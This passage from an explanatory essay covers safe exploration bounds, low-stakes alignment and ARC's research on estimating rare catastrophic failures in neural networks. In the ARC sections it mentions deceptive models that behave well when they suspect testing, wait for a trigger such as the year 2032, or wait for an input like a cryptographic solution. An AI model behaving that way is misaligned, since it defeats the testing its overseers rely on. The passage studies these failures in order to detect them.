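For ten arms, with $b=1$, $\eta=10^{-6}$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is $3\times10^{15}$, ignoring a constant factor. Nearly all of it comes from the term $1/\eta$.

Suppose the learner has a guess $\hat q_i$ at $q_i$, the true distribution of cases in which arm $i$ causes a catastrophe. The guess must satisfy $\hat q_i(x)\ge q_i(x)/a$ for every case $x$, so that it never underestimates the probability of a dangerous case by more than a factor of $a$. The learner draws ordinary cases from $p$ to measure rewards and extra cases from $\hat q_i$ to measure risk. It multiplies the risk in each extra case by $p(x)/\hat q_i(x)$ to correct for drawing the case from $\hat q_i$ instead of $p$. It also caps the penalty in any one case at $a(b+\epsilon)$.

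The cap can't make a dangerous arm look good. If an arm's true average penalty is above $b+\epsilon$, its capped average is still at least $b+\epsilon$, which is more than any reward can offset. The required number of cases now grows like

$$K\big(b+a(b+\epsilon)\big)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

which doesn't depend on $\eta$. With the same numbers and $a=10$, it is about 430,000. With a worse guess, $a=1{,}000$, it is 3.6 billion.

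If every case either ends in a catastrophe or doesn't, then with $a=10$ the guess $\hat q_i$ puts at least a tenth of its weight on cases where a risky arm fails. Trying 29 cases from $\hat q_i$ is therefore enough to be 95% sure of exposing an arm that has any risk. With cases from $p$, the learner would need about 30 million without a catastrophe to be equally confident that an arm's risk is below one in ten million. So almost all the difficulty is in finding a guess that is partly right for every arm, and the theorem assumes we already have one.

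Applying this to a robot also requires defining a case carefully, because a robot's actions affect its next state. Each case would have to be a whole environment, such as one day's weather and ice, and each arm a whole policy. The distribution $p$ is then the same for every policy, but the guess changes with the policy, because a robot that walks along the bank and one that crosses the ice have accidents on different days.

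A second version drops both the fixed distribution and the separate exploration phase. At each of $T$ steps, an opponent sets the rewards and risks after seeing how likely the learner is to choose each arm. The learner picks an arm, then decides at random whether to check it or use it. It sees the reward and the risk only if it checks the arm, and earns the payoff only if it uses the arm.

The learner now needs a guess about how often to check instead of a guess about where the dangers lie. The guess must never be below the ideal rate, and in total it may exceed the ideal only by a constant factor. Again, one arm must always be safe. Under these assumptions, both the number of checks and the shortfall compared with the best single arm grow like $T^{5/6}$, whatever the risk tolerance. Ignoring constants, the learner would check 10% of the steps in a run of a million, and 1% in a run of a trillion.

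For some systems, the safe arm can be doing nothing, but that isn't safe for a car in traffic or a drone in the air. In the first version, the exploration phase is harmless only if the agent can't affect anything outside the simulation.

### When no single decision matters much

All of these difficulties come from events that must not happen even once. In his later essay *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes the opposite case, a *low-stakes* situation, in which a few bad decisions would do little harm, so what matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain.

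When individual mistakes do no lasting harm, developers don't have to anticipate difficult inputs. The system may behave badly for a while after the inputs change, but it learns from the new data before the damage adds up. DAgger, for example, retrained the racing kart's policy on whatever the agent encountered, and falling off the track did no lasting harm.

Christiano measures the stakes with a number $\rho$, the most that one decision can change the total outcome if the system behaves well from then on. Let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before new data can affect the system. Over $T$ decisions, the aim is to lose no more than about

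$$\rho\,k\sqrt T$$

compared with a system that always does what its developers want. For $\rho=1$, $k=100$ and a hundred million decisions, the loss is about a million, or 0.01 per decision. If one decision can do a million times as much damage, the loss may be 10,000 per decision and the bound is useless.

The derivation compares the two systems one decision at a time. The loss from each decision is the difference it makes if every later decision is good, and these losses add up to the total loss. In the earlier analysis of imitation, $u$, the loss from a single wrong action, played the same role as $\rho$. Low stakes therefore rule out steps like "forward" at Edge.

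The bound holds for standard training methods if the loss is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice, partly because any failure to find the best network should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike.

Low stakes alone don't make a system safe. Christiano thinks AI could still do great harm in a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps, if people didn't understand the steps. Retraining corrects only the behaviour that someone recognises as bad. He splits the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and admits that nobody quite knows how to formulate the second part. His transcript oracle was an attempt to do so.

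### Estimating failures that nobody has found

The adversarial game can punish only the catastrophes that the adversary finds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano now leads, wants to estimate how often a model would fail without finding a single example. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. Let $M(x)$ be its proposal for a project $x$, and let $C$ be a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic proposal. The goal is to estimate

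$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

for some distribution $D$ of inputs, then train the model to make the estimate smaller.

ARC's researchers argue that searching for bad inputs may not be enough. Users will try inputs that the testers didn't, and some will look for harmful ones with more resources than the testers had. A capable model might also behave well whenever it suspects a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

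The probability that the detector flags a proposal could be estimated without any examples of flagged proposals. Suppose the detector flags a proposal only when 20 separate features are all extreme. If each feature is extreme for one input in 100, and the features are independent, all 20 are extreme together with probability $10^{-40}$. This is too rare to measure by sampling, but it can be calculated from the probabilities for each feature, which are easy to measure.

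The estimate depends on assuming independence. In one of ARC's own counterexamples, the first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes it again and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time and can't capture the function treats the answers as independent coin tosses, and estimates that they match half the time. Such a method could similarly underestimate the chance of harm from a model whose parts work together to cause it.

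The proposal also requires someone to choose $D$, and the choice matters as much as it did for a supervised test. If $D$ gives every real input at least $1/a$ of its true probability, the same condition as for the bandit's guess, then the real failure rate is at most $a$ times the rate under $D$. ARC suggests broadening $D$ by adding noise to the training inputs, or sampling from the process a team of testers uses to generate attacks.

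But a distribution can be too wide to be useful. If $D$ gives equal weight to every prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, each prompt has a probability of about $10^{-470}$. An estimated failure rate of $10^{-100}$ would then give almost no information about failures on the prompts people write. ARC's researchers also accept that a deceptive model might wait for an input the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. They hope to deal with this by understanding the inputs as well as the model does.

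The first experiments were much smaller. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports tests on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token, which had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about the computation of 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually not have produced the event.

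The best methods used *importance sampling*, as the bandit learner did. They drew inputs from a distribution where the event is more common, then corrected for the difference. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity did worse, though still better than plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that trigger the event, so training against its estimates is essentially adversarial training. The tests also used inputs whose tokens were independent of each other, which isn't true of real text, and they covered only behaviour that lasted a single token, whereas a harmful plan would span many.

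ARC has since turned to simpler networks and a more definite goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that for any type of network, some method can estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. The method may use a short explanation of how the particular network works. ARC's researchers expect that a method that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

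ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. But random networks haven't learned anything, so these results don't show whether the method could find a hidden tendency produced by training. For trained networks, the 2025 work had only partial results, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

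ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, says the team has also spent very little time on real inputs. It would allow sampling to learn what users ask for, because training may have shaped the model to fool us but nothing has shaped the users that way. This is reasonable for a chatbot that answers separate questions, but less convincing for an agent, whose earlier actions help determine its later inputs. Samples collected from one policy may not represent the inputs the next one will receive.

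In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is about as easy as training the networks. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.
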